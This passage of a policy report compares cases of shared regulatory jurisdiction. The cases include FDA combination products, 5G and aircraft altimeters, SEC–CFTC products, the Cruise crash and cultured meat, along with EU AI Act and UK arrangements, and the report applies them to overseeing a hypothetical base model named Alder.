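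By then more than five years had passed since Prevor's request, and the FDA had not begun reviewing the skin wash for safety or effectiveness. The 60-day limit had produced a quick first answer but could not prevent a long dispute over whether that answer was lawful. In the Cures Act, Congress later barred the agency from deciding that a combination product's primary mode of action is that of a drug solely because it has some chemical action in or on the body.

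### Genus's contrast agents

The second case concerned Vanilla SilQ, a line of *contrast agents* made by Genus Medical Technologies. Contrast agents make tissues and organs easier to see in medical scans. The FDA acknowledged that the products appeared to be devices but treated them as drugs. It claimed that it could choose which rules to apply when a product meets the definitions of both a drug and a device. It had long regulated contrast agents as drugs and wanted to treat them all alike.

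Genus, a small company, estimated that clearance as a device would cost about $60,000 and approval as a drug about $500,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Genus Scores Win in FDA Battle Over Classification of Product* (2021). RAPS reported that drug status would also bring annual costs of more than $186,000.

In April 2021 a federal appeals court ruled for Genus, in an opinion by Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson (2021). The court reasoned that Congress had written detailed device rules that vary with a product's risk, and that those rules would mean little if the FDA could regulate any device as a drug (summarized in Justia's *Genus Medical Technologies LLC v. United States Food and Drug Administration*, 2021). If a product meets the device definition, the FDA therefore has to regulate it as a device.

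*Genus Continues to Sow Confusion and May Prompt Congressional Action*, a commentary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, points out that the court did not decide whether a contrast agent is a device. The judges doubted that the answer was obvious and sent the question back to the agency. Even so, by August the FDA was telling companies that it might have to move some approved drugs to the device rules, Craven (2021) reported in *After court defeat, FDA shifts to regulating some drugs as devices*. In December 2022 Congress amended the law so that all contrast agents count as drugs, which gave the FDA the result it had wanted.

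The FDA reasonably wanted to treat similar products alike, and Genus reasonably objected to paying eight times as much because of a choice that the statute did not clearly allow. Settling the dispute took a court to interpret the definition and Congress to change it. A lead centre or better consultations could not have done so.

### One agency and one commissioner

This system works inside a single agency, the FDA. The Office of Combination Products is part of the FDA commissioner's office, and the commissioner has authority over all three centres. If the drug and device centres disagree, they can take the question to the policy council or to the commissioner. The centres work largely under one statute, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, although the FDA licenses biological products under a second statute. A company can rely on a confidential master file at any of the three centres.

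Even with those advantages, consultations between the centres often ran late. The FDA, the OCC and NHTSA belong to three departments and apply different statutes, and no official below the president has authority over all three.

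## Cases in which separate agencies had to agree

Many other US agencies share duties across departments, and Congress set up some of them as independent commissions. The average law gives power to almost three executive agencies, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, and agencies start most of their joint policymaking without being ordered to.

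### When a second regulator helps

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in government against the complaint that it is waste. He had been on an airliner that developed a rudder fault but landed safely because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. He argued, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), that unreliable parts can form a very reliable organisation if they back one another up. If two regulators work independently and each misses 10 percent of dangerous faults, only 1 percent will get past both.

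The calculation assumes that the agencies' errors are independent. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted on the blog Farnam Street, warns that backups designed to be independent may not be so in practice. Suppose two agencies rely on the same report from Alder's developer, and the report omits 5 percent of the model's dangerous faults. Each agency might still miss 10 percent overall, but together they would now miss about 5.3 percent. Adding more agencies that rely on the same report could not bring the figure below 5 percent.

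A second agency can also change how hard the first one works. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011) explains that two agencies may compete to develop expertise if each could gain or lose authority. An industry that wants lenient treatment also has to win over both. But each agency may leave the work to the other, or they may interpret the same law differently. In a model Gersen describes, a second agency helps when the agencies' aims are far from those of Congress, but when their aims are close, it mostly gives the first agency a reason to do less.

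Gersen also describes *underlap*, where no agency has authority. It can be hard to tell from a statute whether two agencies both have authority or neither does.

### Tools for coordination

Freeman and Rossi's *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) argues that agencies with overlapping powers rarely do exactly the same job, so the main problem is coordination rather than duplication. It describes several ways Congress can make one agency take account of another, from weakest to strongest.

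| Tool | What the deciding agency must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to consult | Nothing; it may ask for advice | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), when it registers a pesticide |
| Duty to consult | Ask for advice, though it keeps the decision | Any federal agency whose project could threaten a protected species |
| Duty to respond | Publish the advice and a reply | The EPA, when it writes pesticide rules |
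| Default position | Follow the advice unless it conflicts with the law, and publish findings | The energy regulator, when it licenses a dam |
| Concurrence | Get the other agency's agreement | The Interior Department, on rules for coal mining waste |

A duty to consult can give the consulted agency almost a veto. For example, an agency that ignores wildlife officials' advice on a protected species risks penalties and defeat in court.

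Agencies can also sign a memorandum of understanding, usually a short document that divides up tasks or sets terms for sharing information. These agreements bind agencies less firmly than joint rules do, because courts generally can't enforce them and an agency that objects can block one by refusing to cooperate.

Freeman and Rossi describe a case in which naming a lead agency wasn't enough. In 2005 Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate permits for power lines on federal land. Nine agencies signed an agreement the next year that put the department in the lead, but applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. A new agreement in 2009 gave the lead to the departments that manage most of the land, set deadlines and created a single record for all the reviews. White House staff helped negotiate it, which may have mattered as much as the terms.

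### 5G and aircraft altimeters: two kinds of proof

A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by bouncing a weak signal off the ground. Pilots and automatic systems use the reading to land in poor visibility and to avoid hitting terrain. Altimeters use frequencies between 4.2 and 4.4 gigahertz (GHz). In March 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened the band from 3.7 to 3.98 GHz to powerful 5G mobile services.

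FCC rules forbid *harmful interference*, which includes anything that endangers a radio service used for safety. Aviation researchers had given the FCC results from laboratory tests in which 5G-like signals disrupted altimeters. T-Mobile's consultants disputed the tests. The FCC concluded that the tests didn't show harmful interference was likely in reasonable scenarios, and that the gap between the 5G and altimeter bands and the power limits should protect well-designed altimeters. It encouraged the aviation and wireless industries to keep studying the problem.

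The FAA, which regulates aviation, wanted evidence that altimeters would work in the worst conditions an aircraft could plausibly meet. It would not accept a hazard at one airport even if the others were safe. An inconclusive test could therefore support the FCC's decision to go ahead but leave the FAA without the proof it needed.

In October 2020 RTCA, a body that develops US aviation standards, published a larger study. Its researchers measured in the laboratory how much interference altimeters could tolerate, then calculated the strongest 5G signals that aircraft might encounter. In the worst cases, signals exceeded the safe limit by 14 decibels (about 25 times the power) for airliners, 45 decibels for helicopters and 48 decibels (about 63,000 times the power) for smaller aeroplanes.

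The wireless industry objected that the study combined the most sensitive altimeters with unlikely conditions, and that other countries were using 5G at similar frequencies without reported accidents. The first objection is fair if the question is how often interference would happen, since a worst-case study can't be used to estimate that. The second is weaker because some of those countries used lower power or restricted transmitters near airports.

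### The delays of 2021 and 2022

In December 2020 the FAA and the Transportation Department wrote to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which represents federal agencies on spectrum matters, to ask that the spectrum auction be postponed. The agency did not put their letter in the FCC's public record. The auction went ahead and raised about $81 billion, so any later restriction would take away something companies had paid for.

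AT&T and Verizon planned to start 5G service on 5 December 2021. They postponed it by a month after the FAA warned of possible interference, and in early January they agreed to wait another two weeks. The FAA prohibited some low-visibility landings where 5G signals might be present. On 18 January the companies agreed to leave some transmitters near airports switched off. Service began elsewhere the next day, but several foreign airlines still cancelled flights.

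White House and Transportation Department officials negotiated these delays with the companies. No agency had ordered them, and the companies could have refused. The companies also gave the FAA detailed data on the location and power of their transmitters. Using these data and tests of particular altimeters, the FAA had cleared about 90 percent of the US commercial fleet for most low-visibility landings by the end of January. Much of the disruption might have been avoided if the FAA had received the data a year earlier.

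Airlines then fitted filters or replaced altimeters, mostly by the middle of 2023. The FAA put the cost at $26 million for about 1,000 US aircraft that still needed work, while the International Air Transport Association, an airline trade group, put the industry's cost at more than $638 million. Verizon, AT&T and 19 other licence holders promised to limit their signals until January 2028.

### The 2026 altimeter rules

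In July 2025 Congress ordered the FCC to auction more spectrum, even closer to the frequencies that aircraft altimeters use. This time the FCC and the FAA worked to a common timetable. The FCC approved its order on 22 July 2026, and the FAA announced the same day that it would issue its own rule (FAA, 2026) two days later.

The FAA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026) gives large passenger and cargo airlines until 30 December 2030 to install radio altimeters that can withstand the new signals. Other aircraft with radio altimeters have until October 2034. Broderick (2026) reported that new mobile services may start in the 75 largest markets in December 2030 and elsewhere in July 2031.

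The FAA's calculation starts with the strongest transmitter the FCC allows, 35 feet from the aircraft. It then adds a safety margin of 6 decibels, or about four times the power. For stray signals inside the altimeters' own band, it adds another 5 decibels in case several transmitters are close together. The figures below are in decibels relative to one watt per square metre per megahertz.

| | Main 5G signal | Stray signals in the altimeter band |
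|---|---|---|
| Strength at 35 feet | 0.4 | −93 |
| Safety margin | 6 | 6 |
| Allowance for several transmitters | None | 5 |
| **Total** | **6.4** | **−82** |
| **What a new altimeter must withstand** | **9.5** | **−82** |

The main signal leaves 3.1 decibels to spare, but the stray signals use up the whole allowance.

CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, wanted the FAA to assume a horizontal distance of 300 feet. Because signal strength falls with the square of distance, that assumption would have made the calculated signal about 73 times weaker. The FAA refused, partly because an altimeter has to warn pilots who have strayed too close to the ground or an obstacle.

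CTIA also submitted a survey of nearly 12,500 towers, more than 88 percent of which had only one base station. The FAA pointed out that a few had three, and found over 230 places with three in its own records. Both sides accepted that these clusters were rare. CTIA thought they were rare enough to ignore. The FAA thought it had to allow for them because they existed, but it cut that allowance from 6 decibels to 5.

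The FCC also changed its rules, tightening the limit on stray signals from the band it had opened in 2020 and reducing the permitted power by a factor of about 2,000. The two agencies' rules are now compatible, which they were not in 2020.

The FAA expects the new altimeters to cost between $4.8 billion and $7.1 billion. Winners of the spectrum auction will pay US operators an estimated $3.8 billion to $5.6 billion in rebates, so foreign operators will bear most of the rest. Both industries had a financial reason to cooperate. The FAA assumed that without its rule nobody would bid for the spectrum, because companies remembered what had happened after the previous auction.

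Some disagreements remain. The European aviation regulator, EASA, advised the FAA to wait until experts had validated a new industry standard, and warned that airlines might otherwise have to replace altimeters again. The FAA decided that waiting would put the 2030 deadline at risk. One member of the public questioned whether the rule was needed, since no systematic interference had occurred. But the limits on 5G signals and landings were in force throughout, so it is hard to tell whether the risk was small or the precautions worked.

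### Securities and futures

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates investments such as shares. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. A future on one company's shares could reasonably fall under either agency.

In the early 1980s the SEC and the CFTC disputed which of them should regulate several new financial products. Their chairmen, John Shad and Philip Johnson, negotiated a division that Congress put into law in 1982. The SEC got options on securities, and the CFTC got futures on broad stock indexes. The agencies could not agree on who should regulate futures on single shares, so the accord banned those futures. The ban was supposed to be temporary but lasted until 2000.

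Congress then made these *security futures* subject to both agencies. A firm already registered with one could register with the other by filing a notice instead of a second full application. But the agencies had to agree on margin, the deposit that traders put down. Trading began in 2002 with a minimum margin generally set at 20 percent. The agencies lowered it to 15 percent in late 2020, shortly after the only US exchange still trading security futures closed. High margins may have hurt the market, though traders could get much the same exposure from options.

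The financial reform law of 2010 created another product that two agencies regulate. A swap is a contract to exchange payments that depend on something such as a price or an interest rate. The CFTC regulates most swaps, and the SEC regulates those tied to a single security or a narrow group of them. Both agencies regulate a *mixed swap*, such as one whose payments depend on both the price of oil and the price of an oil company's shares.

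The agencies issued joint rules for these products in 2012. For some privately negotiated mixed swaps, dealers registered with both agencies follow the futures law and a list of provisions from securities law. Other firms can ask to follow one agency's version of parallel requirements. The agencies have 120 days to issue a joint order, and if they don't, they must publicly explain why. This deadline is weaker than the FDA's for choosing a lead centre, where the firm's proposal takes effect if the FDA doesn't decide in time.

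Freeman and Rossi note that Congress rejected proposals to merge the SEC and the CFTC during the 2010 reforms. Since then the agencies have tried to cooperate more closely. In September 2025 their staffs jointly stated that existing law did not stop registered exchanges from handling certain crypto products, and the agencies held a public meeting on harmonising their rules. In March 2026 they signed a memorandum of understanding and started a joint programme on product definitions, margin, reporting and examinations. The SEC also published an interpretation of how securities law applies to crypto assets, and the CFTC said it would follow that interpretation when applying its own statute.

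The clearest early change was that crypto firms got better guidance on which agency's rules applied. The memorandum did not change the statutes or remove either agency's authority, and much of the programme needs further rules.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

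Cruise met federal and California officials the next day. Its staff played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging, which more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about. A law firm investigating for Cruise later found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA, the federal vehicle regulator.

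California's motor vehicle department said it learned from another government agency that a Cruise driverless car had dragged a pedestrian. It asked for the full video, received it on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the full video at their first meeting. The state utilities commission, which regulates paid rides, also complained that Cruise had withheld information from it.

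In 2024 Cruise paid penalties to the commission and to NHTSA. It also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

The agencies had received different accounts of the same event through separate meetings and forms. They had not disagreed about how safe a robotaxi must be. A common incident file would have let them compare what they knew, but if Cruise alone had supplied it, every agency might have received the same incomplete account. Overlapping oversight helped in this case because one agency had information that another lacked.

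### Cell-cultured meat

Companies can grow meat from animal cells in tanks. The FDA regulates most food, but the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) inspects meat and poultry, so both had a plausible claim to regulate the new products. The two agencies announced a plan to share the work in November 2018 and signed a formal agreement in March 2019.

The FDA oversees cell collection, cell banks and cell growth. Responsibility passes to the USDA at *harvest*, when the company removes the cells from the tank to make food. The FDA gives the USDA the information it needs to decide whether the cells can go into meat products. The USDA then inspects the processing and must approve the label. The FDA oversees most seafood throughout.

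In November 2022 the FDA told Upside Foods that it had no further questions about the safety of the company's cultured chicken. The USDA allowed Upside and another company, Good Meat, to begin commercial production in June 2023. This was more than four years after the FDA and USDA made their agreement, although developing and reviewing the products may have taken most of that time. Several states have since banned cultured meat, which an agreement between two federal agencies could not prevent.

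Harvest is a convenient place to divide responsibility because each batch is harvested only once and inspectors can see when it happens. The release of a base model is a less natural boundary. Alder's developer may keep changing the model after a hospital has started using it, so neither the developer's regulator nor the hospital's could treat its stage as finished.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who settled it | Was evidence shared? | Time to agreement |
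|---|---|---|---|
| 5G and altimeters | White House and transport officials brokered the delays; the agencies later aligned their rules | Detailed transmitter data came late | More than six years from the first FCC order to matching rules |
| Single-share futures | Congress | The agencies shared oversight after 2000 | 18 years from ban to legalisation |
| Mixed swaps | Congress required joint rules | The joint rules allow it | Two years |
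| Cruise crash | Each agency acted separately | Not fully at first | No joint decision |
| Cultured meat | The two agencies | Yes, at harvest | Under four months from plan to formal agreement |

Courts can also settle jurisdiction. The Federalist Society's *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* describes the CFTC and the federal energy regulator opposing each other in court over alleged manipulation of natural gas futures. An appeals court ruled for the CFTC in 2013. That settled which agency could act against the trader, but litigation is a slow way to answer a question that comes up with every new product.

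Sharing evidence helped when an agency lacked facts, as the FAA did about transmitters and California did about the robotaxi. It helped less when agencies had the same facts but wanted different levels of certainty. The FCC and the FAA could both read the RTCA study in 2020, but they reached compatible rules only after Congress had ordered another auction and someone had agreed to pay for new altimeters.

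These cases prove that such failures can happen, even between experienced agencies. They can't show how often, because disputes that ground flights or end in court are documented at length, while a question two officials settle by phone may never be recorded. The cases also differ in too many ways to show which tool works best. The agencies may have agreed quickly on cultured meat because the dividing line was clear, or because no company was selling it yet, so none had a business to lose.

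## How the European Union and Britain fit general-purpose AI into sector law

American agencies have mostly worked out their shared duties case by case, often after a dispute had started. The European Union tried to divide the work in advance through its AI Act. Britain has left AI to its existing regulators and encourages them to coordinate.

### How the AI Act connects to other laws

The Act classes some deployed systems as *high-risk*. Their makers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and logs, give users proper instructions, make human oversight possible and achieve appropriate accuracy and security. How these requirements apply to a product depends on the law that already covers it. In July 2026, the EU amended several of the links between the Act and these other laws through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and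 of the Council* (2026)). The table includes these changes.

| Product built on Alder | How the high-risk requirements apply | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software | Directly, as part of the assessment under medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Factory robot | Through machinery rules, which the Commission must amend to reflect them | 2 August 2028 |
| Driving or aircraft software | Through vehicle or aviation rules, which the Commission must write with them in mind | No fixed date |
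| Agent that assesses consumers for loans | Directly, with financial supervisors enforcing them at banks | 2 December 2027 |

The AI Act's link to sector law is weakest for vehicles and aircraft. Few of its provisions apply to them directly, and the Commission only has to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes new rules for the sector, which leaves it wide discretion. One result is EASA's proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation. The Omnibus extended the same duty to seven more articles of EU aviation law that the original Act had missed.

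Lending software has no product safety law of its own, so the Act itself classes systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. The bank checks its own compliance without an outside assessor. Its financial supervisor normally enforces the Act, and the bank can meet some duties, such as quality management and log-keeping, through procedures that banking law already requires. A loan agent that deals only with companies is not in this category.

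### A diagnostic system, step by step

Suppose a firm builds software on Alder that reads chest X-rays and suggests a diagnosis, and plans to start selling it in the EU in late 2028.

1. The firm classifies the software under device law. Diagnostic software usually belongs to a class that needs review by a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has authorised to assess products.
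2. The software is itself a medical device and needs a notified body, so it is high-risk under the Act. If device law let the firm certify the software alone, it would not be.
3. The firm gets information about Alder from the developer and tests the finished system.
4. The firm puts its evidence for both laws into one technical file. Device law requires the clinical evaluation, for example, and the Act requires automatic logs.
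5. The notified body checks the file and the firm's quality system in a single procedure. If both pass, the firm declares that the software meets both laws and can sell it throughout the EU.
6. The firm monitors the software in use and reports incidents under device law. To avoid double reporting, the Act adds only incidents that breach fundamental rights, such as discrimination.
7. The firm can later make changes that the first assessment already covered. Any other substantial change needs a new assessment.

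This is simpler than two separate approvals, but the notified body still has to judge two kinds of evidence. Like an American change control plan, the last step works only if the firm knows when Alder is about to change.

Under the Omnibus, a firm that starts selling a device before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model of device without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. This avoids a rush to reassess products already in hospitals. However, moving to a new version of Alder could well count as a significant change, so the firm would have a reason to stay on the old version even if the new one were safer.

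### What Alder's developer must tell the device maker

Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give certain documents to firms that intend to build on them. The documents must cover:

- the tasks the model can perform and the developer's rules on acceptable use
- its architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- what a firm needs, technically, to integrate it
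- where relevant, the type and origin of the training data and how the developer selected them.

The developer can protect its trade secrets. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice promise to answer reasonable requests for more information, normally within 14 days.

These documents describe Alder in general. The X-ray firm could learn from them how large an image it can submit, but probably not how often Alder misses a small tumour. They also contain little about training data. Under the Act, the data behind a high-risk system should be relevant and sufficiently representative. It is hard to see how the firm could show this for the data its supplier used to train Alder, though it could at least show it for its own X-rays.

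A second, more demanding duty requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply fully with the Act. The wording in the Omnibus expressly includes suppliers of AI models, and the exemption for free, open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models. The Omnibus also made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These rules would give a small device maker some bargaining power. But the duty doesn't apply to medical devices until August 2028, and the two companies may disagree about what the maker needs.

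If the firm instead adapts a finished product, such as the developer's own chatbot, for diagnosis, the firm becomes responsible for the new system. The developer must give the firm documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A cautious developer could include such a statement in its terms of use. The rule on written agreements has no such exception.

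If a national authority investigating a high-risk system can't get the information it needs about the base model, it can ask the EU's AI Office to obtain it. The AI Office then has 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant. This helps the authority once the X-ray software is on the market. A notified body that needs the same information before certifying the software can't make this request and has to get the information through the firm.

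### When the AI Office supervises a deployed system

The AI Office always supervises the general-purpose model itself. Under the Omnibus, it also supervises a system built on the model if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both. There are exceptions for products with their own safety law, critical infrastructure, courts, and some systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions. The AI Office also supervises systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever developed the model.

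| System built on Alder | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| X-ray software from an independent firm | National device authority |
| X-ray software from Alder's developer | National device authority |
| Hiring tool from an independent firm | National authority for the AI Act |
| Hiring tool from Alder's developer or its sister company | AI Office |
| Loan agent that a bank builds for its own use | National financial supervisor |
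| Lending tool that Alder's developer sells to banks | AI Office for the developer; national financial supervisor for the bank |

This rule makes sense because, if Alder's developer also makes the hiring tool, one authority can trace a fault from the tool back to the model without asking another for documents. But an identical tool from an independent firm would have a different supervisor, even though it posed the same risk to job applicants. The lending tool would have two supervisors, which could both investigate the same loan refusals from different starting points.

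A national authority that suspects a breach can still ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will. The AI Office is less free to share information with national authorities, because it can use what it collects about these systems only for the purposes of the Act. If the AI Office learned that the lending tool misread payslips, a bank supervisor could not simply use that information in a case under banking law.

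### Comparing the Act with device law and banking law

In June 2025, the committee of national medical device authorities and the board that coordinates the AI Act published joint guidance on how the Act fits with medical device law. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) announced it as a set of frequently asked questions. The guidance explains the duties of AI device makers under each law, including risk management, data, technical records, human oversight and monitoring after sale. *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act, MDR* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that it also covers changes a maker has planned in advance.

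The guidance treats the laws as complementary. The Act doesn't change a device's risk class under device law, and a maker can use one quality system and one set of documents if they fully satisfy both laws, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a summary for device makers. The guidance is useful for paperwork, but it is weak evidence that the laws don't conflict, because it was written to help companies comply and no notified body had yet applied the high-risk requirements to a device. It isn't legally binding. It also predates the Omnibus, so any copy that gives August 2027 as the starting date is outdated.

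In November 2025, the European Banking Authority, which coordinates the EU's national bank supervisors, published a comparison of the AI Act's duties for credit scoring with EU banking and payments law, including the rules on capital, computer resilience and consumer credit. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines.

The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that this doesn't mean the two frameworks fit together seamlessly. For instance, it can be unclear whether a statistical technique combined with some automated decision-making counts as AI under the Act. A bank that isn't sure whether the Act covers its scorecard may have to assume it does and do the extra work. The two views are compatible, because the banking authority looked for duties that clash, while Hogan Lovells describes the effort of working out which duties apply and meeting them together.

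### The dispute over medical devices

Medical devices nearly left this arrangement in 2026. Section A of the Act's list of product laws covers those to which the high-risk requirements apply directly, such as medical device law. Section B covers those with the lighter link, such as vehicle and aviation law. On 26 March the European Parliament voted by a large majority to move medical devices to Section B, according to Medical Device Network. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep medical devices under both the Act's high-risk requirements and medical device law. Its position prevailed, as the trade group MedTech Europe acknowledged. The final law moved machinery to Section B but kept medical devices in Section A.

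MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues for the move with the example of a company that makes cancer pathology software. Device law already requires the company to show that its software is clinically valid and to keep it safe throughout its life. The trade group argues that a separate procedure for the AI component would repeat that work without adding a useful safety check. That objection is fair, but the Act already folds its requirements into the device assessment. The Act does require extra evidence, some of which is new. A clinical study might show that the software finds most tumours without showing that it keeps adequate logs or works equally well for different groups of patients.

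Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argues that after such a move AI devices would keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful high-risk duties. The campaign group doesn't think copying the Act's requirements into device law would close the gap. The treatment of machinery partly answers this worry, because the Omnibus requires the Commission to carry the requirements over by a set deadline. The Commission's separate proposal for medical devices looks weaker. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the high-risk requirements would apply to devices only if the Commission adopted a further act.

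That proposal, from December 2025, is part of a wider revision of device law. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote on the revision in December. A progress report from the Council of the EU had suggested a later vote. Parliament and the Council would still have to agree on a text, so a firm designing its X-ray software today has to plan for requirements that could change before they first apply.

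As a compromise in the meantime, the Omnibus requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's duties it will limit because a product's own law protects people at least as well. The Commission might find, for example, that device law already covers most of the Act's rules on risk management but not its rules on logs. If it does this carefully, it could remove much of the duplication without moving devices to the other list.

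### Delays and scarce assessors

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as lending and from August 2027 for products such as medical devices. The Omnibus postponed the first group by sixteen months and the second by a year. According to its preamble, this was because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready, and compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly bought time. The delay doesn't show that the requirements will be too costly once the standards exist.

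Notified bodies are another likely bottleneck, because device law had a shortage of them before the AI Act. By October 2022, device makers had submitted about 8,100 applications for certificates under the EU's new device rules, and notified bodies had issued fewer than 2,000 certificates. In 2023, the EU responded by giving makers of many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to switch to the new rules. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still listed delays in patients' access to devices among the problems the current revision is meant to solve.

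Under the AI Act, a notified body will also need a designation that matches the systems it assesses, and the Omnibus introduces codes for this. A body assessing the X-ray software would probably need one code for medical devices and another for systems built on general-purpose models. To save time, bodies already designated under device law can submit a single application for both laws where device law provides for one. For now, they can also assess AI systems if their national authority has checked that they are competent.

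These bodies must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. It isn't clear whether a body that has applied but is still waiting keeps its temporary power to assess AI systems. The article sets only a deadline for applying, but the preamble describes the power as lasting 18 months, so it would end six months before the requirements for devices begin. If the preamble is right, a slow designation process could leave the X-ray firm with a complete file and nobody available to assess it.

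### Britain's regulators and their forum

The British government set out five principles for AI in a 2023 white paper: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to contest decisions. It asked existing regulators to apply them within their own powers and did not create an AI regulator. The MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices, would therefore deal with the X-ray software, and the Financial Conduct Authority would deal with most questions about the loan agent. The data protection regulator could look into both.

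Four British regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The competition, data protection and communications regulators founded it in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined the next year. The forum has no power over its members, which still act under their own statutes and make their own decisions.

In April 2024 the forum opened its AI and Digital Hub, a one-year pilot with about £2 million of government money. A firm with an innovative product could submit a question that concerned at least two of the four regulators and get one free, joint answer. The forum also published anonymised versions of some answers for other firms to learn from. A bank might have asked how its loan agent could explain refusals while meeting both data protection and financial rules. But the answers were informal and did not bind the regulators, so the bank would still have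 carried the risk that one of them might later take a different view.

The Hub would have been little use to the maker of the X-ray software. The MHRA isn't a member of the forum, so a question about device law and patient data would have involved only one of the forum's four regulators and wouldn't have qualified. The MHRA and three other health bodies run a separate advice service for health care. When the pilot ended, the forum turned to broader themes, starting with AI agents. In autumn 2025 it asked firms where they found the rules unclear.

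The MHRA has also run its own trials through the AI Airlock, in which it works with companies, the health service and other experts to find out what evidence a difficult AI device needs. The first round, which ended in spring 2025, had five products. One used a large language model to answer clinicians' questions from national treatment guidelines, and another monitored AI tools in hospitals for declining performance. The MHRA chose seven more for a second round that autumn. Taking part doesn't authorise a product for sale. Twelve products are enough to show reviewers where their usual methods fail, but the Airlock could not handle nearly as many applications as European notified bodies receive.

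### Whether Britain's approach is better

Britain's approach started sooner. The Hub opened more than two years before the EU's high-risk requirements were first due to apply to lending, and the Airlock finished its first round more than a year before that date. Neither needed a new technical standard or a designated assessor before it could start. British regulators can also change their advice as models change, whereas the EU needed a new regulation to move a date.

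British regulators, however, depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them about a base model. Britain has no general equivalent of the European duties to document a model for the firms that build on it and to agree in writing on the help they need. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, but it mainly looks for serious risks such as cyberattacks rather than clinical errors such as missed tumours. If Alder's developer refused to explain an update, the MHRA could act against the X-ray software but would have much less power over the developer.

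Existing regulators also leave gaps. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, warned in 2023 that large parts of the British economy, including recruitment, had no regulator or were only partly regulated. Regulators also have limited funding. In 2024 the government gave them £10 million to improve their AI skills, which a parliamentary committee called clearly insufficient.

The duties the EU places on model developers could indirectly help some British regulators. A British firm that also sells its X-ray software in France can ask Alder's developer for the documents EU law requires and, if its contract allows, show them to the MHRA. A firm that sells only in Britain would have to persuade the developer to provide the same information voluntarily.

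## A shared evidence file for the base model

European law is meant to get information about Alder to the firms that build on it. The FDA is considering a different approach, in which the developer would give confidential information to the regulator and could withhold it from customers.

### How a master file works

A *master file* is confidential information that a supplier submits to the FDA so that other firms can rely on it in their applications without seeing it. Suppose a chemical company makes a slippery coating for catheters, the thin tubes that doctors insert into blood vessels. Catheter makers have to show that the coating isn't toxic, but the chemical company won't tell them the recipe because they might make the coating themselves.

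1. The chemical company sends the FDA a file with the recipe, the manufacturing process and the results of toxicity tests.
2. A catheter maker asks to use the file. The chemical company grants a *right of reference*, which is written permission for that applicant to rely on the file or on stated parts of it.
3. The catheter maker puts the permission in its own application, along with its tests of the finished catheter.
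4. An FDA reviewer reads the file with the application and judges whether the coating is suitable for that catheter.
5. If the file has a gap, the FDA explains the details to the chemical company. The catheter maker learns only that there is a problem with the file.

Years can pass between the first step and the fourth. For drugs, the FDA ordinarily reviews a file only when reviewing an application that refers to it, according to a post on the legal blog network LexBlog. The agency never approves the file. If another company puts the same coating on an implant that stays in the body for life, the reviewer has to ask whether toxicity tests that were adequate for the catheter lasted long enough for the implant.

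Drug companies rely on master files for ingredients and packaging. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, gave MedTech Dive the example of a gel capsule whose maker doesn't want to share its ingredients or process. If a capsule maker changes its drug master file, FDA rules require it to notify every firm it has authorised to rely on the changed information.

Covington (2025) suggested using the same mechanism for AI models in drug development. A drug company that uses another firm's model may need to know how the firm built it, and may even need to test it further. The developer may be unable or unwilling to give that much access.

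### The FDA's proposal for base models

In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA asked for views on *foundation model device master files* ("foundation model" means the same as "base model"). Developers and the platform companies that host models for others could file these voluntarily under the FDA's existing programme for device master files. Innolitics, a consultancy, reports that FDA staff suggested that programme in 2024, when the firm asked about a model used as a component of another company's device.

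According to Innolitics and Hall Render, the file could contain:

- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data
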